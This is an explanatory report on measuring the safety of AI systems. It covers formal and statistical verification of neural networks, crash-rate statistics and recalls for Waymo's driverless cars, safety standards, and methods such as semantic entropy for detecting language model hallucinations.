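Katz and colleagues showed that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. They did this by translating a well-known logic problem, 3-SAT, into a network. In 3-SAT, someone has to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause of three terms contains at least one true term. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can check a clause:

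1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

The result is 1 if at least one term is true and 0 otherwise. A method that verified every ReLU network in polynomial time would therefore also solve every 3-SAT problem in polynomial time, which no known algorithm does. This is a worst-case result, and many practical questions are much easier.

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, put the practical limit at a few thousand neurons. But the benchmarks in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) include VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters, and at least four of the seven ranked tools attempted it. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, calculates ranges for each layer and splits cases where the ranges are too wide, much as in the two-unit example. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the original solver to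 convolutional networks.

How hard a network is to verify depends more on the property being checked than on the number of neurons. If the property covers only tiny changes to one photograph, most units stay on or stay off throughout, so the verifier doesn't have to split them into two cases. A property covering all photographs of pedestrians would be much harder to verify, and nobody can define that set of images with equations. Kaulen and colleagues still call the verification of neural networks an open problem. Their scoring also allows for mistakes by the tools, giving 10 points for a correct result and deducting 150 for a wrong one.

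### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing works for much larger classifiers, but its guarantee holds only with a stated probability. The developer makes many copies of an input, adds different random noise to each, and takes the classifier's most common answer. If f is the original classifier, the smoothed classifier g is

g(x) = the class c with the highest Pr(f(x + ε) = c), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

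Here σ is the strength of the noise. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a tight guarantee for this classifier. Its answer stays the same for every change to x smaller than the radius

R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where p_A is the probability of the most common class and p_B that of the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values.

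The formula works because a small change to x shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly. A change of size d can lower p_A to no less than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ), and can raise p_B only by a similar amount. The radius is the smallest d at which p_A and p_B could become equal.

Suppose a developer uses σ = 0.5 and 1,000 noisy copies of a photograph, and the classifier labels 950 of them "stop sign". The exact binomial method from the eye-screening trial gives a lower limit of 93.7% for p_A at 95% confidence, so p_B is at most 6.3%. The radius is then 0.5 × 1.53, or about 0.77. If the classifier had labelled all 1,000 copies "stop sign", the radius would be 1.37. With 100,000 copies, all labelled "stop sign", it would be about 2.0, so a hundred times as much computing extends the radius by less than half.

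These distances are small for a photograph. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.5 allows one colour value in one pixel to change by half its range. If the change is spread evenly over the 150,528 values in a typical ImageNet input, each can change by 0.0013, about a third of the smallest step in an ordinary image file. Cohen and colleagues built an ImageNet classifier that was both correct and certified at that radius for 49% of images.

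The certificate also covers only the stability of the answer, so a certified answer may be wrong. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) uses the same procedure to find altered images surrounded by a region in which the smoothed classifier gives the wrong class. The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, which runs the network on many copies of each image. At 1,000 copies per image, a camera taking 30 images a second would need 30,000 network runs a second.

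### A failure limit set by an authority

Levy and Perl propose a different kind of certificate. They argue that laws such as the EU AI Act require high-risk systems to be safe but don't give a number for acceptable risk or a way to check it. In the first stage of their proposal, an authority publicly fixes an acceptable failure probability and the range of input changes the system must tolerate. In the second, the developer uses two sampling tools, RoMA and gRoMA, to calculate an upper bound on the failure rate. The system passes if this bound is no higher than the acceptable probability. The tools need only the system's outputs, so an outside body could repeat the test after every update.

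The first tool, described in *RoMA* (Levy and Katz, 2021), takes an image that the network classifies correctly and generates about 1,000 randomly altered versions, for example by changing each pixel value by up to 0.04. For each version, it records the highest confidence score given to any wrong class. The version counts as a failure if that score is above a threshold such as 60%.

RoMA fits a normal curve to the scores and calculates how much of the curve lies above the threshold. It does this instead of simply counting failures because they may be too rare to appear in the sample. In one example, the scores averaged 49.9%, with a standard deviation of 5.9 percentage points. The threshold was about 1.7 standard deviations above the average, which implies a failure rate of about 4%.

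In tests on CIFAR-10, the scores for fewer than 13% of images passed a standard test of normality. When scores fail, RoMA applies a Box-Cox transformation, which raises them to a power chosen to make them look more normal, and tests again. If they still fail, it gives no result. With the transformation, RoMA produced an estimate for 82% of images in one experiment and 90% in another.

gRoMA extends this to a whole class of images by averaging the RoMA results. Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023), in *gRoMA*, used 100 images per class and found average robustness between 99.52% and 99.91%. They then applied Hoeffding's inequality to limit the error of each average to five percentage points. That margin is more than ten times the estimated failure rates, so even if it holds, it only limits failures to roughly 5%.

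The calculation also misapplies Hoeffding's inequality, which requires a range that the results can never leave. The team used five standard deviations on either side of the average, estimated from the same results. The only range known in advance is 0 to 1, and with that range the inequality's upper bound on the probability is above 1 for 100 images, so the bound provides no guarantee. A five-point margin at 95% confidence would take 738 images per class.

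### The comparison with exact counts

*Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025) checks RoMA by comparing it with Exact Count, an algorithm from *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023). Exact Count uses a formal verifier to test whether any input in a region causes a failure and whether any produces a correct output. If the region has both kinds of input, the algorithm cuts it in half and repeats the test on each half. The exact failure rate is the share of the original region taken up by parts where every input causes a failure.

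On six small artificial networks, RoMA's estimates were within one percentage point of the exact rates. Exact Count did not finish within 24 hours on any of the five ACAS Xu networks, so the sub-1% agreement that Levy and Perl cite does not extend to them. Marzari and colleagues had, however, calculated intervals for the same networks with a faster method that combines verification with random sampling. The failures here are violations of the property about distant, slower intruders:

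| ACAS Xu network | Marzari and colleagues, 99% interval | RoMA estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 0.45% to 5.01% | 0.82% |
| 2.3 | 1.23% to 4.21% | 1.76% |
| 2.4 | 0.74% to 3.43% | 1.04% |
| 2.5 | 1.67% to 4.10% | 1.91% |
| 2.7 | 2.35% to 5.22% | 2.79% |

All five estimates fall inside the intervals, though in the lower half of each. RoMA took less than 16 minutes per network, compared with about four hours for the other method. The counts also show how common failures are, which the original proofs did not, since a single counterexample can exist whether failures make up a billionth of the region or 3% of it.

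But this evidence covers only common failures. The lowest exact rate in the comparison was 10.6%, about 100 million times the aviation limit of one in a billion. For rates of 1% or more, a developer could estimate them by running 10,000 random inputs and counting the failures, without fitting a curve.

### The braking network

Levy and Perl illustrate their proposal with an automatic emergency braking system that uses a camera to detect pedestrians. They set the limit at one failure per billion hours of operation and divide it among three causes: glare, scratches on the lens and sensor noise. The failure probabilities, weighted by how often each condition occurs, must add up to no more than the limit:

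Σ (share of time in condition i) × Pr(failure in condition i) ≤ 1 / 1,000,000,000

Suppose noise is always present, glare occurs 1% of the time and scratches 0.1%, and each is allotted a third of the total permitted failure probability. The network may then fail with a probability of about 1 in 3 billion when noise is present, 1 in 30 million when glare is, and 1 in 3 million when scratches are. This is a useful way to turn one limit into separate requirements, but the developer would need driving data to estimate how often each condition occurs.

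The demonstration stops at the procedure. Levy and Perl report no particular network, no images and no measured failure rate, and say that a full validation would require a real deployed system. They also write that Hoeffding's inequality lets a developer calculate the necessary sample size in advance, without giving the figure. For a margin of one in a billion at 99% confidence, it is

n = ln(100) / (2 × 0.000000001²) ≈ 2.3 × 10^18

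gRoMA applies the inequality to its average over the original images, so this is the number of separate labelled photographs. Exact binomial limits would require far fewer, about 4.6 billion test cases without a failure, but that is still a huge number of independent photographs. The limit is also per hour, while RoMA's estimate is per altered image. Converting one into the other requires knowing how errors in successive images are related, as with the runway camera.

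### Extrapolating to rare failures

As with the landing system's errors, the estimate depends on the extremes of the normal curve. A sample of 1,000 scores rarely extends much beyond three standard deviations from the average, so the normality test cannot check the curve beyond that.

Suppose the wrong-class scores for a photograph average 30% with a standard deviation of 5 points. The 60% threshold is then six standard deviations above the average, and RoMA estimates a failure rate of one in a billion. If one alteration in 100,000 makes the network switch to a wrong answer with high confidence, the true failure rate is 10,000 times higher. But a sample of 1,000 alterations has only a 1% chance of including one of these failures, so the estimate will almost certainly stay the same. Neural networks are known for such sudden changes, which is why researchers began to study their robustness.

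*QuantifyML* (2021) reported a milder version of this. For three image classes, a model appeared 100% robust in sampling, but a count over all the permitted changes revealed some that caused misclassifications.

Levy and Perl point out that RoMA was accurate in a test on typing errors even though the scores were not normally distributed. It estimated that 94.44% of the errors would leave a language model's answers unchanged, and an exhaustive count gave 94.61%. But more than 5% of the errors changed the answer, so this test also measured common failures.

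### Noise around known images

The larger problem is that the tools start from photographs the network already classifies correctly, so their scores leave out its ordinary mistakes. The network in the gRoMA study misclassified 6.3% of its test images, yet its robustness scores were all above 99.5%. Similarly, a braking network could overlook one pedestrian in 16 and still pass, provided noise did not change its answer for the other 15.

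Random changes to each pixel also differ from the conditions a car encounters. Glare, for example, alters a whole area of the image, which independent changes of up to 0.04 will not reproduce. A developer can simulate glare, but the result depends on how realistic the simulation is. Neither approach would produce a pedestrian in an unusual costume or a street unlike those in the photographs. The landing system made its largest errors on runways absent from its training data, and adding noise to images of familiar runways would not have revealed those errors.

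Levy and Perl acknowledge many of these limits. They write that sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic region and so certify an unsafe system, and that the guarantee fails if the scores are not normal. The certificate doesn't cover unfamiliar inputs, changes in the data after approval, or deliberate attacks. An authority could also choose a range of input changes that misses the real hazards. Levy and Perl describe both tools as academic methods that industry has not yet adopted.

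They consider these limits manageable. When the scores are not normal, they suggest narrowing the range of input changes until the scores are normal, and recording the excluded changes as uncertified. But the excluded changes could be the dangerous ones.

The first stage does not depend on these tools. An authority could set a public limit on the failure rate and require developers to show that they meet it, using exact binomial bounds on independent cases from real operation. About 3,000 such cases without a failure would support a limit of one in a thousand at 95% confidence, which is far weaker than one in a billion.

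### The ISO/IEC 24029 series

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC cover both approaches in a series on the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a technical report, surveys existing methods and includes a chapter on statistical ones (ISO/IEC, 2021). Part 2 explains how to select, apply and manage formal methods to prove robustness (ISO/IEC, 2023).

Part 3 will do the same for statistical methods, but the ISO/IEC catalogue still lists it as under development. The draft that ISO/IEC (2025) circulated for comment dates from December 2025, and voting on it closed on 28 April 2026, according to the project record. Its stated scope is the choice and use of methods, so an authority following Levy and Perl's proposal would still have to set the acceptable failure probability itself.

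BSI's *Guidance and requirements for uncertainty quantification in AI systems*, which the British standards body published for comment, proposes a separate international document on uncertainty because the existing ones, including the 24029 series, do not consider the subject in detail.

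## Crash statistics as evidence for driverless cars

The braking network was an example with no driving record. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Researchers can count the real crashes in a record like this without having to simulate glare or estimate how errors in successive images are related. But fatal crashes are rare. In 2013, Americans drove about 92 million miles for every road death.

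### How many miles a claim about deaths needs

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to match that rate, which is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If deaths occur independently and at a constant rate of λ per mile, the number in n miles follows the Poisson distribution:

Pr(X = k) = e^(−λn) × (λn)^k / k!

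The probability of no deaths is e^(−λn). It equals 5% when λn is about 3, which is the rule of three from the eye-screening trial with miles in place of patients. For the human rate, this gives

n = 3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover the required distance. If one death occurs, the requirement rises to 435 million miles, because the expected number of deaths, λn, must then be 4.74 for the probability of at most one death to be only 5%.

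These distances show only that the cars are no worse than people. Suppose their true rate λ is lower than the human rate H. The upper limit on the measured rate is then typically about λ + 1.645 × √(λ/n). It falls below H when

n = λ × (1.645 / (H − λ))²

Cars that are 20% safer would need to drive about 5 billion miles. Even then, they would pass the test only half the time, because the measured rate can exceed the true rate by chance. For an 80% chance of passing, 1.645 becomes 1.645 + 0.842.

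| Situation | Miles needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| No deaths | 275 million |
| One death | 435 million |
| Cars truly 20% safer, 50% chance of passing | 5 billion |
| Cars truly 20% safer, 80% chance of passing | 11 billion |
| Cars truly 5% safer, 80% chance of passing | 215 billion |

Kalra and Paddock describe the third and fourth rows as demonstrating a 20% improvement, but passing the test shows only that the cars' rate is below the human rate. Proving an improvement of at least 20% would take more miles or safer cars.

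Large improvements are much easier to detect. Cars with an 80% lower death rate would have an 87% chance of passing after 578 million miles, since they could have up to two deaths and still pass. Testing injury rates also takes far less driving. By RAND's figures, driverless cars would need to drive 3.9 million miles without an injury to demonstrate that they match the human rate of reported injuries.

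### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo compares its cars with human-driven passenger vehicles on surface streets in the areas where it operates. It takes its own crash data from reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The comparison counts crashes regardless of fault, but leaves out those in which the Waymo car was legally parked or nothing touched it.

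Waymo's published rates and differences imply that its cars had 183 crashes with a reported injury, while average human drivers would have had about 1,024 over the same distance, which is the 82% reduction the company reports.

The human figure depends on several adjustments, including one for injury crashes that are never reported to the police. Waymo uses a federal estimate that 32% are missing, and correcting for this raises the human rate by almost half. Without the correction, the reduction would be about 74%. Crashes in which an airbag opened offer a useful check, because Waymo makes no such correction for them and still finds an 82% reduction.

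Waymo also gives more weight to human crash rates in the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The resulting benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles. Waymo's own rates in the two cities are similar, at 0.67 and 0.86, so much of the difference between its 90% reduction in San Francisco and its 65% reduction in Los Angeles comes from the human benchmark.

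The comparison also depends on whether it counts crashes or crashed vehicles. When two human drivers collide, police data contain one crash but two crashed vehicles. Waymo counts vehicles for both its own fleet and human drivers, which is correct because its fleet usually contributes one vehicle to each crash. Counting human crashes instead would nearly halve the human rate and make Waymo look worse than it is.

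Other differences remain. For example, the available mileage data do not allow an adjustment for time of day. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the comparison does not show that Waymo is safer than a sober, attentive human driver.

The reductions vary widely by type of crash. In this table, the intervals apply exact Poisson limits to Waymo's counts and treat the human rates as known:

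| Injury crashes | Expected for human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94% to 98% |
| Rear-end | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36% to 58% |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 | 82% | 69% to 91% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% | 90% to 99.7% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84% to 97% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74% to 94% |
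| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63% to 92% |
| All types | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

Rear-end collisions make up nearly half of Waymo's crashes but only about a sixth of human drivers' crashes. Waymo's count includes cases where another driver ran into a Waymo car, and Waymo's software can do less to prevent those.

The intervals cover only chance variation in Waymo's crashes. They do not include uncertainty about the share of human crashes that go unreported, which may differ between cities.

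### Deaths and serious injuries

Waymo publishes no separate comparison for deaths because it considers its mileage too small. RAND's arithmetic supports this. At the national rate from 2013, 271.3 million miles of driving would involve about three deaths, so even a record with no deaths would give only 94.8% confidence that the true rate is below the national one. The national rate is also a poor benchmark for Waymo's data, because it includes freeways and rural roads and counts people killed instead of vehicles in fatal crashes.

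The best available evidence comes from crashes that seriously injured or killed someone. Waymo's figures imply three of these, compared with 58 for human drivers. This is a 95% reduction, with an interval from 85% to 99%, calculated as above. Deaths probably fell too, but three crashes are too few to estimate by how much. The count could also rise, because Waymo leaves out cases for which it does not yet have a police report.

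Waymo has also simulated its software in reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. These simulations cannot include kinds of crash that only a driverless car would cause.

### Assessments from outside the company

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, analyzed the federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers removed duplicates and judged which crashes a person would probably have reported to the police. According to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), only 22% of 736 crashes met that standard, including 64 involving driverless Waymo cars.

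Over about 50 million miles, the driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The interval for the first figure is roughly 59% to 75%, accounting only for chance. Results by city ranged from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where there was little data. In San Francisco the reduction was only 35%. These results show how much the choice of outcome and benchmark can matter, though they are not directly comparable with Waymo's 90% figure, which covers only injury crashes.

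The institute still relied on Waymo for the mileage. Companies must report their crashes but not their miles, and only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. Researchers cannot compare crash rates for the other companies, but they can compare the mix of crash types, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does.

Insurance claims don't depend on what drivers tell the police. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries. Compared with newer cars that have driver-assistance features, the reductions were 86% and 90%. The insurer Swiss Re carried out the study with Waymo, so it is only partly independent. But the different methods show that Waymo's cars are in far fewer injury crashes on city streets.

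### Closed freeway lanes

On 11 April 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past closure signs into a freeway construction zone. Five more incidents followed on 19 April, and on 18 May seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software had failed to recognise the zones or had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles, began updating their software on 16 June and started to resume freeway driving on 25 June.

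The update did not solve the problem. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that there were eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November. Another car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling the repeated entries "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). Waymo then stopped freeway rides nationwide and issued a new recall covering 4,488 vehicles. At the end of November it was still working on a fix. Waymo reports no collisions or injuries in these incidents.

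Other recalls concerned unusual situations too. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes one that followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic and something briefly blocked the car's view of the officer. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns flooded roads. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) concerns cars that stopped for a school bus but set off again while its red lights were still flashing. Waymo updated the software, but NHTSA is investigating whether the update worked, because most of the known violations happened after it.

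### Why the average did not reveal the problem

Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, so freeway incidents could not affect it. Entering a closed lane without hitting anyone would not count as an injury crash on any road.

But even an average that included freeways could hide such a fault. Suppose a car meets a closed lane once every 10,000 miles, enters one closure in 100, and injures someone in one of every 100 entries. This would raise Waymo's rate from 67 injury crashes per 100 million miles to 68. If the cars entered one closure in ten, the rate would be 77, which is within the 95% interval of 58 to 78. Yet there would be, on average, one injury crash for every 1,000 of these cars that passed a construction site with a closed lane.

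The incidents also came in clusters because the cars run the same software. Seven cars made the same mistake on 18 May. The Poisson calculation treats crashes as independent, so a shared fault can make its intervals too narrow. Errors that persisted from one image to the next had the same effect for the runway camera. A fault that had caused no injuries in 271 million miles could cause several injuries in one night.

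California's decision is therefore consistent with the low injury rate. The DMV was judging the danger to road workers in one situation, and the average rate gives almost no information about that danger.

### Software updates and new roads

The Poisson calculation also assumes a constant crash rate, so strictly speaking, each software update should restart the count of miles, as with the runway network. Waymo combines all versions because separate results would be less precise. An analysis at 7.1 million miles had already found 80% fewer injury crashes, so the combined results have been fairly stable, but the latest version could still be worse than earlier ones.

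Suppose a new version drives 5 million miles and has three injury crashes. The exact interval for its rate is 0.12 to 1.75 per million miles. This is clearly better than the human rate of 3.77, but the new version could still be more than twice as dangerous as the old ones. To show that it was better than human drivers on serious injuries, it would need to drive about 14 million miles without one. Waymo's fleet drives millions of miles a week, so it could collect that evidence within weeks, but the update would have to be on the road first.

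Testing a repair for a specific fault requires data from situations where that fault can occur. By the rule of three, Waymo's cars would need to encounter about 3,000 different road closures without entering any to show, with 95% confidence, that they enter fewer than one in 1,000. Thirty cars passing the same cones should count as roughly one test, and miles without closures provide no evidence about the repair.

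The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work, such as certain roads, speeds and weather. Freeways add higher speeds and different hazards, so the record from city streets is only indirect evidence of safety on freeways. Waymo acknowledges that it has too few freeway miles for a separate comparison.

### Combining engineering evidence with miles driven

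RAND's calculation uses only the driving record. A developer also has evidence from design reviews, simulations and tests of safety systems. Bayesian inference can use this evidence to set starting probabilities for different failure rates, then update them with the road results. But when there are few or no failures, the result depends heavily on the starting probabilities, and choosing them for mathematical convenience can make the estimate more optimistic than the evidence justifies.

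Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial belief from the developer. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) start from a belief such as 90% confidence that the car has met its engineering goal. They then consider every set of starting probabilities that fits this belief and use the one that gives the least favourable answer.

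Let the goal ε be a death rate 100 times lower than the human rate p, and let θ = 0.9 be the prior confidence that the car has met it. The least favourable assumption puts the 90% exactly at ε, the worst rate that still meets the goal. It puts the other 10% just above p, because an unsafe car with that rate has the best chance of a clean record. After n miles without a death, the probability that the car is at least as safe as a human driver is therefore at least

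θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn))

At 69 million miles, a car at ε would have a 99% chance of a clean record and a car at p a 47% chance. The formula gives 0.893 / (0.893 + 0.047), or 95%. The distance is a quarter of RAND's 275 million miles, and the team's conference paper, *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), makes the same comparison. However, the 95% here is the probability that the car is safe, given the developer's prior belief, while RAND's 95% is how often a test would detect an unsafe car.

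Most of the saving comes from the prior confidence. If θ were only 50%, the car would need 273 million miles.

One death raises the requirement to about 1.6 billion miles, compared with 435 million in the Poisson calculation. The developer also has to state the lowest possible death rate, for example one per 10^15 miles, which is above zero because a tyre can fail on any car. The least favourable assumption now puts the 90% at that limit, where a death would be almost impossible, so a death is strong evidence that the car belongs to the unsafe 10%.

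The method shows how prior evidence affects the result, but someone still has to justify the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest looking at how often similar systems with similar verification later proved free of safety faults, but driverless cars have few predecessors. Repeated failures after a software fix, as with the closed lanes, would be a reason for a lower figure.

For a new version or environment, Zhao and colleagues extend the method to two failure rates, one before the change and one after. The developer must also justify a belief about how the two rates are related. This makes past miles useful again, but only to the extent that there is evidence that the change did not make the car less safe.

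### Safety cases and regulation

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Waymo uses one when deciding whether to release its software, and later checks that decision against the crash record.

UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, sets out what a safety case should cover but does not set a maximum crash rate. It also requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds that test particular claims in the safety case. For the claim that a car avoids closed lanes, the indicator could be the number of entries per 1,000 closures. If that number exceeded its threshold, the developer would have to investigate and correct the car or the safety case, even if nobody had been hurt. This kind of measurement could have revealed Waymo's problem in April, which the injury rate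 could not have done.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies to AI components in road vehicles. Developers who follow it set safety requirements for these components, justify the data used to build and test them, and continue to check them in operation. Evidence about the network that detects cones would fall under this standard, whereas the crash record is evidence about the whole car.

UN vehicle experts have drafted a global regulation for automated driving that combines a safety case with audits of the manufacturer, physical tests and reports from vehicles in use. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Waymo's comparison would not be enough to show this, because its benchmark includes careless and drunk drivers.

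California adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles in April 2026 (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Developers of light vehicles must complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before they can apply for deployment (Fredly, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). Developers of heavy vehicles must complete 500,000 miles in each phase.

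The 50,000-mile requirement provides very little statistical evidence of safety. Driving that far without an injury crash supports an upper limit of 60 injury crashes per million miles, about 16 times Waymo's benchmark for human drivers. The requirement can expose obvious faults, but most of the case for safety has to come from other evidence.

Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo must show that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before the DMV lifts its freeway restriction.

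## Estimating whether a language model's answer is right

A false answer from a language model such as ChatGPT is hard to recognise because it usually reads as fluently as a true one. Researchers call such answers hallucinations. If a score showed that an answer was probably wrong, the software could look up the answer, pass the question to a person or decline to answer.

A language model does calculate probabilities, but they describe text. It writes one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. The probability of a whole answer s to a question x is the product

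P(s | x) = P(s₁ | x) × P(s₂ | s₁, x) × … × P(s_N | s₁, …, s_(N−1), x)

The probability a language model gives to an answer is the probability of that exact wording, which can differ from the probability that the answer is true. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" all make the same claim, but each wording gets only part of the probability. Longer answers also get lower probabilities. If every token has a probability of 90%, an answer of three tokens has a probability of 73% and one of 20 tokens has 12%. Researchers often average the logarithms of the token probabilities to remove the effect of length. A popular misconception can still get a high probability, because the model learned from what people write.

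### Asking the model

The problem of wording disappears when the answer is a single letter. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, gave Anthropic's models multiple-choice questions with lettered options and recorded the probability the models assigned to each letter. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated on a wide range of tasks. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made it less accurate and less well calibrated, because it chose that option too rarely.

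For open questions, the team had the model write an answer, then asked it whether that answer was true or false. The probability the model gave to "True" is its confidence score, called P(True). This score was poorly calibrated unless the prompt included solved examples. For short answers, it improved further when the prompt also listed five answers the model had given to the same question.

The team also trained models to predict from the question alone whether they would answer correctly. On new trivia questions, the predictions separated those the model got right from those it got wrong with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.86. On a story-completion task, the same predictor's AUC was only 0.61. Including that task in the training raised the AUC to 0.85.

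A user can also ask the model how confident it is, as a percentage, even when the company that runs the model does not reveal token probabilities. If the company does reveal them, a developer can compute a finer score from the probabilities of the next digit the model could write. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) takes all ten possible digits after "0." and averages the midpoints of their ranges, weighted by the digits' probabilities. The digit 8 covers 0.8 to 0.9, so it counts as 0.85. If 8 has a probability of 60% and 6 has 40%, the score is 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.65 = 0.77.

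A probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's activations, the numbers its network computes while processing text, to predict whether an answer is right. It does not depend on what the model writes about itself, but it needs access to the network and, for training, answers labelled as right or wrong.

### What post-training does to calibration

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, often by reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded outputs more probable.

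Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain why pretraining, which minimises log loss, favours a basic form of calibration. If the probabilities of the model's likelier outputs were too high overall, lowering them together would reduce the loss, so pretraining tends to remove the discrepancy. Post-training has a different objective, so this reasoning may not apply to it.

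OpenAI's plots for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that the pretrained model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but that its confidence no longer matched its accuracy after reinforcement learning. Kadavath and colleagues found similar miscalibration in an Anthropic model, and temperature scaling with T = 2.5 largely corrected it on three tests. They warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause distortions that a single temperature could not fix.

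The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) reports that both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can worsen uncertainty estimates. But developers can train models for calibration. The method in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) of one type of score from 17.6% to 9.7% on familiar kinds of question and from 30.5% to 18.2% on unfamiliar ones.

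### Semantic entropy

Another approach is to ask the same question several times. If the answers disagree, at least some of them must be wrong. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measure this disagreement between meanings instead of wordings:

1. Sample several answers to the question, using the randomness in how the model chooses tokens.
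2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, which a second language model decides.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups, where P(C) is the share of answers with meaning C:

semantic entropy = −Σ P(C) × log₂ P(C)

Farquhar and colleagues describe a model that was asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. It sometimes gave the right answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes KRAS G12D. Suppose ten samples fall into three meanings:

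| Meaning | Answers | Share | Contribution to entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| KRAS G12C | 6 | 0.6 | 0.44 bits |
| KRAS G12D | 3 | 0.3 | 0.52 bits |
| EGFR | 1 | 0.1 | 0.33 bits |

The semantic entropy is about 1.3 bits. If all ten answers had meant G12C, it would have been zero. An entropy based on wording would be 3.3 bits in both cases if no two answers used exactly the same words.

Semantic entropy gives one score per question, so the right answer and both wrong ones all get 1.3 bits. A simpler agreement score is the share of samples that match a given answer, which is 60% for G12C and 30% for G12D.

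The method can weight each answer by its probability when token probabilities are available, but Farquhar and colleagues found that counting works about as well. They tested six models on five sets of questions, including trivia, biology and arithmetic, with ten samples per question. Semantic entropy had an average AUC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for entropy based on wording and 0.687 for a probe. The grouping sometimes failed, for example by separating "1998" from "1 October 1998", which made a correct answer look uncertain.

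Long answers are harder to assess, because two biographies of the same person may cover different facts without contradicting each other. The team had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 little-known people and split them into 150 claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each one three more times. In this small test on one model, the entropy calculated over these answers and the original claim detected false claims better than P(True) or asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true.

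### Results on newer models

Farquhar's team mostly tested models from 2023. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, compared 24 methods that need only the model's text. They used 500 questions from each of three open-ended sets. The table shows AUCs averaged over the three:

| Model | Confidence stated once | Confidence stated in five samples | Semantic entropy, five samples |
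|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
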